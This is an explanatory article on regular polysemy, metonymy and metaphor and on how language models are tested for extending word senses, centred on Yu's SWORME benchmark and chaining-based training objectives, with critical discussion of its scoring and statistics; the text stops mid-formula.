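# How language models extend word meanings: regular polysemy, metonymy and metaphor

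## Word senses, metonymy and metaphor

In polysemy, a single word has several related meanings, which linguists call senses. "Chicken" names a bird and also its meat. "Glass" names a material, a drinking vessel made of it and, in "he drank the whole glass", the liquid inside the vessel. "Grasp" can mean to hold a rope or to understand an idea. Many of these shifts apply to whole groups of words. "Lamb", "rabbit" and "turkey" also name both an animal and its meat, and a speaker who learns the name of an unfamiliar edible bird can use the same word for its meat.

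Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict words. Only in the last few years have researchers begun to test directly whether these models learn regular patterns in how word meanings extend, and whether they can apply them to a word whose second sense never occurred in their training text. Yu (2023), in *Systematic word meta-sense extension*, found that models handled shifts between neighbouring meanings, such as bird and meat, much better than metaphors. Researchers have repeatedly examined this gap since.

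### Related and unrelated meanings

The bank of a river and a bank that lends money share a word by accident, which linguists call homonymy. A polysemous word has related meanings. Pustejovsky (1991), in *The Generative Lexicon*, contrasts homonymy with the related meanings of "bank" as an institution and as a building. The word means the institution when a bank raises its interest rates, and the building when a store stands next to the new bank. Haber and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy*, a survey of the field, report estimates that about 40 per cent of frequent English words are polysemous and only about 4 per cent of English words are homonymous. Some scholars they cite think that practically every noun, verb and adjective is polysemous to some degree.

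The boundary between polysemy and homonymy is unclear because it depends on a judgement about whether meanings are related. One linguistic test, which Falkum and Vicente (2015) discuss in *Polysemy* along with its failures, uses a word once in a sentence that requires both meanings. "Arthur and his driving license expired yesterday" sounds like a joke, because "expired" has to mean "died" and "ceased to be valid" at once. "Lunch was delicious but took forever" sounds fine, although lunch is first some food and then an event. But the joke effect also occurs with related senses, such as the two senses of "expire", so the test cannot separate polysemy from homonymy.

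WordNet, the lexical database that much of this research relies on, lists a word's meanings separately, whether or not they are related. A program that uses it to count words with both an animal meaning and an artefact meaning will therefore include "mouse", where the computer device was named after the animal, and "bat", where the animal and the piece of wood are unrelated.

### Regular polysemy

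The usual definition of a patterned shift comes from Apresjan's *Regular Polysemy* (1974), which is based on Russian. A word with two meanings is regularly polysemous if at least one other word has two meanings that differ in exactly the same way. For example, "chicken" and "lamb" can each mean an animal or its meat, so both are regularly polysemous. Broad categories such as ANIMAL and FOOD are called semantic classes, and a pair of classes that the same word can express, such as ANIMAL–FOOD, is called a sense alternation.

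Yu fits verbs and adjectives into the same scheme by labelling them according to the noun they go with. For example, "grasp an item" and "grasp an idea" show the alternation ITEM–INFORMATION, which "get" and "sell" also have.

Polysemy is irregular when no other word extends its meaning in the same way. Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo (2025), in *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models*, give the example of "star", which can mean a celestial body or a celebrated person, and know of no other English word with that pair of senses. "Luminary" comes close, since it once meant the sun or the moon and now means an eminent person. Falkum and Vicente suggest the verb "run", whose senses in "run a mile", "run a shop" and "run late" seem peculiar to it.

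Apresjan's threshold of one companion word is low, and Haber and Poesio note that several later authors ask for more than one. Lombard, Ulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *The regularity of polysemy patterns in the mind*, searched WordNet for fifteen patterns, checked the results by hand, and counted how many words in each pattern have both senses and how many have only the first. Five names of objects, including "beehive" and "thatch", also name a haircut, while 16,507 do not, yet OBJECT–HAIRCUT is regular by Apresjan's definition. At the other end of the range, 181 words for physical properties, such as "depth" and "acidity", also name psychological ones, and 677 do not, a rate of 21 per cent. Lombard and colleagues conclude that regularity comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no label hides most of the variation.

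These patterns also depend partly on the conventions of each language. In English, "tin" can mean either a metal or a container made of it, but the French word for the metal, "étain", cannot mean the container. Psychologists who asked speakers of fourteen other languages about twenty-seven English patterns found the animal-to-meat pattern in many of the languages and the material-to-object pattern in fewer. Even in English, the animal-to-meat pattern has exceptions, since the usual words for the meat of pigs and cows are "pork" and "beef". A learner, human or machine, therefore needs to learn from usage as well as from general knowledge of animals and cooking.

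### Association and resemblance

Most links between a word's senses are metonymy or metaphor. In metonymy, a word refers to something closely associated with its usual referent. "Bottle" can refer to the wine in a bottle, an animal's name to its meat, and an author's name to the author's books, as in "Proust is on the top shelf".

Metaphor extends a word to something in a different domain that resembles the original in some respect. A river's mouth is like a person's mouth in that both are openings at the end of a passage. A table leg is like a human leg in that it stands underneath a body and holds it up. This resemblance lies much more in the relation between part and whole than in the look or substance of the part, and Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory of analogy makes this kind of likeness central. In "grasp an idea", hardly anything physical is left to compare, and what carries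 over is something like getting hold of a thing so as to be able to use it.

The most influential account of metaphor in linguistics comes from Lakoff and Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). They hold that metaphor is "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another", and that it organises ordinary talk and thought as well as poetry. Their best-known example is ARGUMENT IS WAR, as when English speakers attack positions, defend claims and win or lose arguments. They ask the reader to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, and suggest that outsiders would probably not recognise it as arguing at all. Another example is TIME IS MONEY, which underlies "you're wasting my time". Lakoff (1993) later described such cases as mappings across conceptual domains, meaning general correspondences in thought that particular phrases express.

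The full theory includes the strong claim that thought itself is fundamentally metaphorical (Evans and Green, 2006, *Metaphor and metonymy*). One can doubt this claim and still accept the observation behind it that metaphors come in groups, which is the part relevant to language models. If people use one money word for time, they tend to use several, so they talk of wasting, spending and saving time. A reader who knows that time can be wasted and spent has good reason to guess that it can also be saved.

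There is evidence that metaphor also produces regular polysemy, although linguists have tended to attribute regular polysemy to metonymy and irregular polysemy to metaphor, a view that Haber and Poesio cite. "Leg", "wing", "head", "heart", "vein" and "tongue" (as in the tongue of a shoe) each name both a part of a body and a part of an object. Lombard and colleagues found 93 words with both senses and 1,591 that name only the body part, so about 5.5 per cent have both. They also found 109 animal names that can describe a kind of person, such as "pig", "shark" and "fox", and 3,989 that do not. According to Temerko and colleagues, two researchers began in 2000 by assuming that metaphorical alternations were irregular, but when they ran their extraction program on WordNet, they found metaphors that they had to call regular.

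Both metaphor and metonymy can therefore be regular or irregular. When a model does worse on metaphor than on metonymy, irregularity alone does not explain the gap, because an experimenter can choose metaphors that dozens of words share.

### Two uses of "logical metonymy"

The term "logical metonymy" causes confusion in this literature. In linguistics, it applies to phrases that leave an event unstated. For example, "John began a novel" most likely means that he began reading or writing it, though neither verb appears in the sentence. Similarly, "enjoy a book" means to enjoy some activity that involves the book.

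How does a listener supply the missing verb? One could list a separate sense of "begin" for every kind of object, but the list would have no natural end. Pustejovsky's proposal, the theory of the Generative Lexicon, keeps a single "begin" and puts more information into the noun. Every noun comes with what he calls a qualia structure, four kinds of basic knowledge about the thing it names. His entries for two nouns look like this:

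| Kind of knowledge | "novel" | "dictionary" |
|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | a narrative | an alphabetised listing |
| What form it takes | book or disk | book or disk |
| What it is for | reading | looking things up |
| How it comes about | writing | compiling |

"Begin" takes an event as its object, but a novel is a thing, so the phrase "began a novel" contains a mismatch. The listener resolves it by converting the noun into an event of the kind the verb needs, an operation that Pustejovsky calls type coercion. Suitable events are in the last two rows of the table. The function Q_T returns a noun's purpose and Q_A returns its origin, so Q_T(novel) is the event of reading the novel and Q_A(novel) is the event of writing it. Putting the first into the sentence gives begin(Q_T(a novel))(John), or "John began to read a novel", and the second gives "John began to write a novel".

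Pustejovsky takes "begin" to need an event that leads to an end state, such as reading a novel through. Compiling a dictionary has such an end point but consulting one does not, so his account correctly predicts that "Mary began a dictionary" suggests she is compiling it. "Mary began a rock" is very odd because nothing in the entry for "rock" supplies an event to begin.

He concedes that context can produce any number of further readings (a bookbinder who begins a novel is probably neither reading nor writing it) and claims only that a finite number of readings are defaults. He also acknowledges the opposing view that there is no boundary between knowledge of words and knowledge of the world. On that view, people know that novels are for reading as a fact about novels, and the dictionary entry doesn't need to include it.

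Yu uses "logical metonymy" much more loosely, for shifts between semantic classes that are close together, and calls shifts across greater distances "weak metaphor" or "strong metaphor". The paper's standard example of a metonymic shift is ANIMAL–FOOD. Pustejovsky does discuss "lamb" and "haddock", but he calls them cases of logical polysemy, in which a word alternates between a countable thing and an uncountable substance, and he does not derive them from a missing event. Dictionaries list the meat sense of "chicken", but they don't list "the reading of a novel" as a sense of "novel", so the reader has to work out the event from the phrase. Yu's task doesn't require a model to do that, so a good result on ANIMAL–FOOD is little evidence that a model can interpret "begin the book".

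Sorting shifts by the distance between classes is also complicated because distance does not always indicate the kind of relation. "Pig" for a dirty person is a metaphor, even though animals and people are both living beings and are close in any taxonomy. "Mary owns a Picasso" is a metonymy that shifts from a person to a painted object, a much more distant class.

The term "coercion" has also broadened. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, credit the idea to Pustejovsky, with the example "begin the book", but adopt a broader definition in which any word that clashes with its grammatical setting takes on a meaning that fits it. Their test sentences are like "I drank the bottle", where a container stands for its contents.

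### What a language model computes

Models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the base version of BERT, a model Google released in 2018). Older methods gave each word one fixed vector, so "chicken" had the same vector whether it meant the animal or the meat. In each sentence, newer models compute a token's vector, called a contextual embedding, from the token and the words around it. Words with similar uses tend to get vectors that are close together, so researchers use the distance between two embeddings as a rough measure of difference in meaning. Temerko and colleagues point out that a few of the numbers often dominate such comparisons, and they used both raw and rescaled vectors in theirs.

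BERT and related models learn by masked-word training. The training program hides a random selection of the tokens in a passage (15 per cent in Yu's experiments). The model uses the words on both sides of each gap to assign a probability to every candidate token, and the program then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the hidden token. This gives the model at least the opportunity to learn sense alternations. For example, the same nouns fill the gaps in "the farmer fed the ___" and "we roasted the ___", so a model that has linked the two gaps will predict both more accurately.

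GPT-2, LLaMA and the models behind present-day chat assistants are trained instead to predict each token from only the tokens before it. Haber and Poesio illustrate the animal and meat senses with a chicken that pecked for seeds and a chicken that was seasoned and served with potato wedges. Both of their sentences start with "The chicken", so a left-to-right model computes the same vector for "chicken" in each, because the texts are identical up to that point. Information about which sense is meant can appear only in the vectors of later words. The same is true of "grasp" in "grasp an idea", where the noun that settles the sense comes after the verb. Comparisons of embeddings between BERT and these models need to account for this difference.

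Both kinds of training produce probabilities, and the other common measurement, surprisal, is calculated from them. A word's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it in its context. With logarithms to base 2, a word with probability one eighth has a surprisal of 3, and a word with probability one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10. Psycholinguists use surprisal because it predicts how long people take to read a word. Research on new senses uses it as a proxy for acceptability. If "knee" has a lower surprisal than an unrelated noun in a sentence about the knee of a chair, the model at least distinguishes the more sensible word from the less sensible one. A single value is hard to interpret, because "knee" may be improbable there if the sense is strange, if "leg" and "back" take most of the probability, or if the word is simply rare. Only a comparison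 between well-matched sentences can separate these explanations.

### Extending a pattern to a new word

A person who has heard "steal" used only of wallets and bicycles, but knows that one can get, grasp or sell both objects and information, will understand "steal information" on first hearing it. Yu calls this systematic extension, in which a word with senses in only one semantic class comes to express a second class that other words already connect with the first. Yu connects this to an old dispute about neural networks. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks could not generalise in this systematic way.

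Testing whether a language model can extend word meanings is hard because large models have probably already seen the phrase being tested. The smallest LLaMA model, with seven billion parameters, learned from about a terabyte of text, and "steal information" must occur there many times. A correct interpretation could come from a learned pattern or from memory, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Even with a rarer word, a model may succeed without having learned a general rule. For example, it may treat "partridge" as food because the word resembles "pheasant" in other respects, not because it has learned a rule about animals.

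Experimenters have responded by making sure that the uses they test are new. Bonial and colleagues include nonce words, which are invented for the purpose, alongside ordinary English. Temerko and colleagues use real words in senses they don't have in English, such as "the knee of the chair". Yu replaced each test word in the training text with two invented tokens, one for each of its senses, and trained a model from scratch on the result.

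## A test that splits each word into two invented tokens

Yu replaces each word with two invented tokens, one for each use, so that the model cannot get the answer from having seen the same word in both uses. The task is called SWORME, short for "systematic word meta-sense extension" ("meta-sense" is Yu's term for a semantic class). The claim that language models do worse on metaphor than on metonymy comes from this experiment.

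### Sorting the uses of a word

To split words automatically, Yu needed a list of semantic classes and a rule for assigning each use of a word to one of them. The list comes from CoreLex, a database of nouns that Buitelaar (1998) built from WordNet for a doctoral thesis of the same name. WordNet sorts noun meanings into about 60,000 synsets, or sets of words that share a meaning, and places each synset under a more general one. Synsets are far too fine to show patterns that many words share, so CoreLex groups them into 39 broad classes, including ANIMAL, FOOD, HUMAN, ARTIFACT, SUBSTANCE, LOCATION, TIME, ATTRIBUTE and COMMUNICATION. Each class has one or more anchor synsets, usually the synset with the same name as the class.

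Yu took the rule for nouns from *Regular polysemy: A distributional model* (Boleda, Padó and Utt, 2012). Each sense of a noun is assigned to the first anchor reached by climbing the hierarchy from that sense. The bird sense of "chicken" counts as ANIMAL because that anchor comes before the wider class LIVING BEING. The meat sense counts as FOOD.

Any errors or gaps in the database carry over to the labels. Buitelaar extracted CoreLex with a program and warns that some entries are inappropriate. Boleda and colleagues found that WordNet listed "almond" as a plant but not as a food. It also gave "laboratory" no sense as a group of people, although a sentence can describe a whole laboratory celebrating Christmas.

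CoreLex covers only nouns, so Yu gives each verb or adjective the class of the noun it goes with. "Cold" in "a cold attitude" gets the class PSYCHOLOGICAL FEATURE, and "cold" said of a liquid gets SUBSTANCE. The rule is convenient but crude, because it can give a verb or adjective two classes when its sense has not changed. One of Yu's sample entries is a sentence about a parcel of air that rises and arrives at a new altitude. An altitude is a quantity, so the rule labels this use of "arrive at" DEFINITE QUANTITY, which separates it from arriving at a LOCATION, even though the air literally arrives at the altitude.

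The sentences come from a set of 1.47 million that Yu and Yang Xu had earlier collected from Wikipedia, with WordNet senses marked for more than 7,500 polysemous words. For SWORME, Yu kept only each word's two most frequent classes, so that every word belongs to exactly one sense alternation. An alternation qualified if at least 50 words had more than ten example uses in each class, whereas Apresjan required only one other word with the same alternation. The fifty alternations that qualified include ANIMAL–FOOD, FOOD–PLANT, ARTIFACT–COMMUNICATION, SUBSTANCE–TIME (wasting food and wasting time) and LOCATION–CONSEQUENCE (reaching a destination and reaching a goal).

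For each alternation, Yu took the hundred words with the most examples. The final data contain 7,346 words (3,155 nouns, 2,576 verbs and 1,615 adjectives) in about 880,000 sentences, or roughly 120 per word. Fifty alternations of a hundred words each would give only 5,000 words, and Yu does not explain the difference.

### "Arrive at" becomes two words

Yu illustrates the procedure with "arrive at", whose object can be a place or a conclusion. The program replaces "arrive at" with the token "galumph" when the object is a place, and with "chortle" when it is a conclusion or something similar, so "arrive at school" becomes "galumph school". Both names come from Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". The program also splits "steal", into "jabber" for purses and "wocky" for knowledge.

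In the vocabulary of a model trained on this text, "galumph" and "chortle" are separate tokens, with nothing to show that they were once the same word. The test gives the model a sentence such as "They finally chortle an agreement" and a list of candidate tokens, and the model has to pick the best replacement for "chortle". The right answer is "galumph", the other token made from the same word.

The example is only an illustration. It pairs LOCATION with PSYCHOLOGICAL STATE, and the altitude sentence pairs LOCATION with DEFINITE QUANTITY, but neither pair is on Yu's list of fifty. ITEM and INFORMATION, the classes in the "steal" example, are not CoreLex class names. The closest phrase to "arrive at a conclusion" in the data is probably "reach a goal".

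In symbols, let w be the original word, m and m′ its two classes, and t(w,m) and t(w,m′) the two tokens that replace it. Let u be a sentence that contains t(w,m′), and let T be the list of candidates. For any token t, h(t,u) is the contextual embedding the model computes for t when t fills the slot in u. The model's choice is

t* = argmin over t in T of ‖h(t,u) − h(t(w,m′),u)‖₂

and the trial is a success only if t* = t(w,m). To carry this out, the program leaves "chortle" in the sentence and records its vector. It then puts each candidate into the same slot in turn, records that vector, and measures the straight-line distance between the two. The candidate with the smallest distance wins.

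Each list holds the target and 99 other tokens, so random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Yu drew the 99 at random from the tokens made out of other words in the same alternation. Yu also tried other ways of filling the list, such as using the tokens whose context-independent vectors were closest to the target's, and saw no significant change.

This differs a little from hearing "steal information" for the first time, because the model has already learned what "chortle" means from many sentences. It has to detect that "galumph", which it has learned only from sentences about places, would behave like "chortle" in a sentence about an agreement. The test therefore measures whether a model treats two familiar tokens as similar, which is a necessary part of extending a word's meaning and probably the easier part.

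### The model and its training

Yu's model has the architecture of the base version of BERT, with about 110 million parameters, but none of BERT's learned weights. Training started from random weights and used only the altered sentences, with the masked-word method, for 50 passes through the data. The resulting model is weak because it learned from so little text. At 150 characters a sentence, its 880,000 sentences come to about 130 megabytes, whereas the released BERT learned from 40 gigabytes. The experiment therefore shows how a small network of 2018 design, trained in 2023 on very little text, handles these shifts. Running the same test on a present-day system would require retraining it from scratch on altered text.

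Yu also varied how much evidence of each pattern the model received. In every alternation, some of the words stayed whole, so the model could see a single word used with both classes. Writing W_train for these whole words and W_test for the split ones, their share is

α = |W_train| / (|W_train| + |W_test|)

and Yu trained separate models for α = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a hundred words in the ANIMAL–FOOD alternation and α = 0.2, twenty words such as "lamb" would keep their ordinary form in both the farmyard and the kitchen, and the other eighty would split. At α = 0 every word splits, and no word in the training text joins the two classes.

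### Above chance with no examples of the pattern

The models did better than chance at every setting, including α = 0, and their accuracy rose as more words stayed whole. Yu concludes from the α = 0 result that the models had already learned some relatedness between the classes from masked-word training, since no word at that setting could have shown it to them.

Yu plots the average accuracies without giving their values, but the chart's scale runs from 0.05 to 0.35, so even the best versions, which had further training, chose a wrong token in most trials.

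A model could beat 1 per cent partly by matching parts of speech. An alternation can contain nouns, verbs and adjectives together, and Yu does not mention matching the candidates by part of speech. If the candidates follow the proportions of the whole data set, about 43 per cent are nouns, 35 per cent verbs and 22 per cent adjectives. A model that had learned only to replace each word with one of the same part of speech would then succeed in about 3 per cent of trials. Two halves of one verb also share features unrelated to their objects, such as the kind of subject they take or the adverbs that go with them. "Galumph" and "chortle" would both follow "finally" quite often, for example. The plotted scores are probably above 3 per cent too, but some of the remaining margin may reflect a word's grammar more than any link between places and conclusions.

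The rise with α has a similar complication. At α = 0.8, an alternation of 100 words has only 20 split words, which yield 40 tokens. Even an alternation of 147 words, the average implied by the total of 7,346, would yield fewer than 60. Both are too few to fill a list of 100, so either the lists were shorter in that condition or they included tokens from other alternations, which are probably easier to reject. Yu's explanation, that models improve when they see more examples of the pattern, is plausible, but easier lists could account for part of the improvement.

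### How close two classes are

The finding about metaphor depends on a comparison between alternations. Yu measured how closely related two classes are by their Wu-Palmer similarity, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on where they sit in the WordNet hierarchy. It comes from Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, a 1994 study of how a program should translate English verbs such as "break" into Chinese. For two concepts C1 and C2, find C3, the lowest category that contains both. Then

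similarity(C1, C2) = 2·N3 / (N1 + N2 + 2·N3)

where N1 and N2 are the lengths of the paths from C1 and C2 up to C3, and N3 is the length of the path from C3 to the top of the hierarchy. Two concepts score high if they are near their shared category and that category is itself specific.

For the pair ANIMAL–FOOD, for example, the categories above "animal" in WordNet's noun hierarchy (Princeton University, 2011) are, in ascending order, organism, living thing, whole, object, physical entity and entity. Those above "food" are substance, matter, physical entity and entity. The lowest shared category is "physical entity", five steps above "animal" and three above "food", so N1 = 5 and N2 = 3. Counting "physical entity" and "entity", N3 = 2. The similarity is 2×2 / (5 + 3 + 2×2) = 4/12, or 0.33.

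The value depends on how depth is counted and which version of WordNet is used. *Dense Embeddings Preserving the Semantic Relationships in WordNet* (2020) gives the measure as twice the depth of the shared category divided by the sum of the two concepts' depths. This again gives 0.33 if the top of the hierarchy has depth 1, but 2/10, or 0.2, if it has depth 0. Buitelaar linked CoreLex to WordNet 1.5, and *The first two levels of the WordNet 1.5 ontology of noun meanings* lists ten separate top categories for that version, with nothing above them. LOCATION and STATE had no shared category in that version. Yu does not specify a version and averages over anchors where a class has more than one, so Yu's values need not match a calculation by hand.

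Yu plotted each alternation's accuracy, averaged over both directions, against the similarity of its classes. Accuracy tended to be higher for alternations between more similar classes in all three settings plotted (α = 0, 0.2 and 0.8). For the plain model at α = 0, the correlation was 0.52, so class similarity accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy (0.52² ≈ 0.27). After further training with either of two extra objectives, correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

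Yu interprets the similar end of the scale as metonymy and the dissimilar end as strong metaphor, and concludes that language models are much worse at metaphor than at metonymy.

### From distance to metaphor

The step from "dissimilar classes" to "metaphor" is the weakest part of the argument, because a metaphor can also join close classes, as "pig" for a dirty person does. The same calculation for a few more of Yu's fifty alternations puts numbers on the problem:

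| Alternation | Example | Lowest shared category | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMAL–HUMAN | "ape", the animal or a person | organism | 0.86 |
| ANIMAL–FOOD | "chicken", the bird or its meat | physical entity | 0.33 |
| ARTIFACT–COMMUNICATION | "book", the object or its text | entity | 0.25 |
| ARTIFACT–ATTRIBUTE | "light", of a box or of a colour | entity | 0.25 |

The ANIMAL–HUMAN pair, which includes "ape" and "pig", has by far the highest similarity in the table. The two senses of "book" involve no metaphor, yet they score the same as "light box" and "light colour", which Yu gives as a typical metaphorical case. Similarity on this scale may differ on average between metonymy and metaphor, but it does not separate the two.

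Yu says the fifty alternations include metonymy, weak metaphor and strong metaphor, but doesn't label them by type in the full list or give an average accuracy for each type. Yu does discuss three alternations individually as metaphorical: ARTIFACT–ATTRIBUTE, LOCATION–CONSEQUENCE and SUBSTANCE–TIME. Their similarities are 0.276, 0.213 and 0.158, which rank 35th, 40th and 44th out of fifty. But the accuracies listed beside them are only for versions of the model with further training, so a reader can't compare the plain model's accuracy on "waste time" with its accuracy on "chicken".

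Distance may also be confounded with part of speech. Boleda and colleagues had tested sixty alternations, all of them among nouns, and 47 of Yu's fifty are on their list. The other three are SUBSTANCE–TIME, LOCATION–CONSEQUENCE and SUBSTANCE–PSYCHOLOGICAL FEATURE, and Yu's examples for them are two verbs and an adjective ("waste", "reach" and "cold"). The example for ARTIFACT–ATTRIBUTE is also an adjective. If the distant alternations consist largely of verbs and adjectives, whose classes come from the neighbouring noun, some of the gap could be a difference between nouns and other words, or between clean and noisy labels. Yu gives no results by part of speech.

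### Choosing the nearest vector

The scoring rule raises a more basic problem, because it may favour close classes by construction. Imagine that the vector for a token is roughly the sum of two parts, one for the word it came from (its grammar, its manner, the company it keeps) and one for the class it expresses:

h(t(w,m),u) ≈ a_w + c_m

The two tokens from "arrive at" share a_w, so the distance between them is the distance between their classes, ‖c_m − c_m′‖. A token from a different verb w′ that expresses the same class as the target shares c_m′ with it, so its distance from the target is ‖a_w − a_w′‖. "Galumph" is closer to the target than that token only if the two classes are closer together than the two verbs.

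Suppose the nearest rival verb is 3 units away. The model picks the right token if the classes are 2 units apart but fails if they are 5 apart, even if every word in the alternation shifts by the same 5 units in the same direction. A model with that uniform shift would score zero despite having learned the pattern perfectly, in the sense that one could predict any word's second vector from its first. A test for the pattern itself would add the average shift between the classes to each candidate's vector before looking for the nearest.

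Real vectors don't fit this sum exactly, and the argument assumes that the lists contain rivals from the target's own class, as Yu's description implies. But the same pressure would remain without such rivals, because a sibling from a distant class starts further from the target than one from a neighbouring class.

Boleda and colleagues had similarly predicted that their own method, which also relied on resemblance, would do better where the two classes in an alternation are more alike. Each noun's vector recorded how often it occurred with various neighbouring words. They represented each class by the average vector of nouns that belong only to that class, such as "cattle" and "robin" for ANIMAL, and each alternation by the average of its two classes. A noun scored well if its own vector lay near the alternation's average.

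For each alternation, their method ranked forty nouns, of which ten had both senses, ten had only the first, ten had only the second, and ten had neither. It had to rank "carp" and "eel" above "lizard", which is an animal but not a food, and "parsley", which is a food but not an animal, so recognising animals was not enough. The method's best average score was 0.399, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random order gives 0.313. It reached 0.709 on SOCIAL GROUP–PSYCHOLOGICAL FEATURE, with nouns such as "democracy", but only 0.361 on ANIMAL–FOOD, the textbook metonymy. These results can't overturn Yu's, because the task was different and the technique much simpler, but they illustrate that which alternations look easy depends a good deal on how one measures.

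### Significance and direction

Yu reports a p-value below 10⁻³⁵ for every correlation on the chart. A p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong as the one observed by luck if the two quantities were unrelated. If the data points are the fifty alternations, a correlation of 0.52 has a p-value of about 0.0001, and a p-value below 10⁻³⁵ would require a correlation near 0.98. Reaching that p-value would take about 500 points with a correlation of 0.52, and about 800 with 0.42, the lowest value on the chart.

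The points behind the calculation must therefore be smaller units than alternations, perhaps individual words, but Yu does not specify. If they are words, the tiny p-value exaggerates the evidence. Similarity is measured between the two classes, so every word in ANIMAL–FOOD has the same value, and a hundred such words are not a hundred independent observations about similarity. There are only fifty pairs of classes to compare, however many words each contains. Even on that stricter count, 0.0001 is small, and the link between similarity and accuracy is unlikely to be an accident, though its cause remains in doubt.

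Averaging over both directions adds further uncertainty because, as Yu concedes, words often extend one way only. It is natural to go from raising chickens to grilling chicken, but not from grilling beef to raising beef. Ideally, the test would order each word's senses by date and use only the earlier-to-later direction, but Yu found no reliable way to date senses on such a scale. Half the trials therefore run against the usual direction of change. For "reach", one trial tests whether the token for destinations can stand in for the token for goals, and another tests the reverse.

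The scoring rule barely captures this difference, because the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions and only the surrounding sentence changes. If metaphors extend meanings in one direction more strictly than metonymies do, mostly from the physical to the abstract, the backward trials would lower the metaphor scores further. Yu reports only the combined figure, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

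Nearest-vector scoring makes distant shifts hard, but a model can still get them right. Yu later trained the same network to make the difference between two classes similar for every word. With the scoring rule unchanged, its accuracy on "waste time" and "reach a goal" rose well above that of a version trained only to pull related senses together.

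## Training a model by analogy

After the masked-word training, Yu trained some of the models further with one or both of two extra objectives. The first follows chaining, an established idea of how words gain meanings. The second, which Yu devised, treats the step from one sense to another as an analogy.

### Chaining

In chaining, a word extends from its existing meanings to new, closely related ones. "Face" first meant a part of the body, and later also an expression on it and the front surface of an object. English speakers used "store" for food long before they used it for electricity, and for electricity before passwords. Lakoff described the process in 1987. If words extend this way, a new sense will usually resemble an existing one.

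Historical evidence gives this some support. *Mental Algorithms in the Historical Emergence of Word Meanings* compared several models of how English words gained senses over a thousand years, and its findings favour a model in which each new sense attaches to the closest existing one. Yu and Xu (2025), in *Infinite Mixture Chaining*, tested chaining on phrases that entered English between 1850 and 2000. Given a noun such as "password", a program had to choose which of 100 verbs people would start using with it. Comparing the noun with all the nouns already used with a verb worked better than comparing it with only the closest one or with their average.

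### Extending one sense at a time

Shortly before SWORME, Yu and Xu (2023) trained a language model on this idea in *Word Sense Extension*. They split words into two tokens as SWORME does, but by individual WordNet sense rather than by broad class. For each of 7,599 words, with 4.27 senses on average, a program gave one randomly chosen sense its own token, the target, and gave all the other senses a shared token, the source. As in SWORME, a network learned from the altered text alone. It then had to find a target's source token among 100 candidates. Yu and Xu repeated the procedure with five different random splits.

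Each candidate's vectors come from its own sentences. Let h* be the target token's vector in the test sentence, and let h₁, …, hₙ be the vectors of a candidate in the n sentences where it occurs. Yu and Xu tried two measures of similarity:

prototype: S = exp(h* · h̄), where h̄ is the average of h₁, …, hₙ

exemplar: S = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(h* · hᵢ)

The dot product inside the brackets grows as the two vectors point in more similar directions. The prototype version compares the new use with a summary of the word's past uses, and the exemplar version compares it with each past use separately.

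Yu and Xu then trained the network to choose well, using 70 per cent of the words, in batches of 16 source–target pairs. With Sⱼᵢ for the similarity of source token j to target token i, the training reduced

J = −Σᵢ log(Sᵢᵢ / Σⱼ Sⱼᵢ)

If the right token has a quarter of the total similarity in its batch, its loss term is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. If its share rises to a half, the term falls to 0.69. The network was tested on the other 30 per cent of the words, none of which it had been trained on in this way.

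The table gives the percentage of trials in which the right token ranked first. Two of the methods are baselines without chaining. One ranks the candidates by how well they fill the gap in the sentence, without using the intended meaning. The other puts each candidate into the target's sentence and compares its vector there with the target's, which is nearly the scoring rule that Yu later used for SWORME.

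| Method | Before the extra training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Comparison in the same sentence | 14.0 | 25.6 |
| Filling the gap | 16.3 | 29.0 |
| Prototype chaining | 21.5 | 35.8 |
| Exemplar chaining | 29.2 | 37.8 |

All four methods improved with training, even though the training did not include the test words, which suggests that different words extend their meanings in similar ways. Yu and Xu attribute the good scores before training largely to WordNet, which often divides senses so finely that the target sense is hard to tell apart from one of the source senses.

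They also report a second score, the average of one divided by the right token's rank, so a first place counts as 1 and a fourth place as 0.25. This average can't be lower than the share of the same trials in which the right token ranks first. But it is lower for the two baselines before training (11.9 against 14.0, and 15.6 against 16.3), so those rows contain an error. The chaining rows don't have this problem.

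Accuracy fell as the target sense got further from the word's other senses in WordNet, and Yu and Xu name strong metaphor and homonymy as the hard cases. Trained exemplar chaining ranked the right token 2nd out of 100 for "cell" in the sense of a prisoner's room, and 4th for reporters who "cover" breaking news. For "grasp" in a sentence about grasping the concept of a mother's death, it ranked the right token 43rd, compared with 82nd for the gap-filling baseline.

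Yu and Xu also applied the training to the released version of BERT, with ordinary words left whole, and built two programs on top that label each word in a text with its WordNet sense. The better program's score rose from 67.8 to 71.5 on senses absent from its labelled data, but hardly changed on senses with more than ten labelled examples (86.8 to 86.6). It also correctly labelled "full" in "full academic potential", which it had previously got wrong.

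### Two objectives for sense alternations

SWORME removes the easy cases, because the two tokens made from a word always belong to different semantic classes. In Yu's view, chaining models fail on many figurative senses because they rely on shared features, and a figurative sense may share few with the literal one.

The extra training uses the words that stayed whole, so it requires α > 0. For a word w and a class m, let h(w,m) be the average of w's contextual embeddings over all its uses in m. Yu calls this average a prototype.

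**Associative chaining** pulls a word's two prototypes together. Each step draws three classes, m, m⁺ and m⁻, such that m and m⁺ form one of the fifty alternations and m and m⁻ do not. It takes a word w that has both m and m⁺, and a different word w′ that has m⁻, and reduces

L_assoc = Σ ( ‖h(w,m) − h(w,m⁺)‖² − ‖h(w,m) − h(w′,m⁻)‖² )

The first term shrinks as the two senses of w move closer together, and the second, which is subtracted, grows as the unrelated word moves away.

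**Analogical chaining** leaves the distance between the senses free and works on the step from one to the other. The step, or offset, is

z(w,m,m′) = h(w,m) − h(w,m′)

and each trial takes two words from the same alternation and reduces the difference between their offsets:

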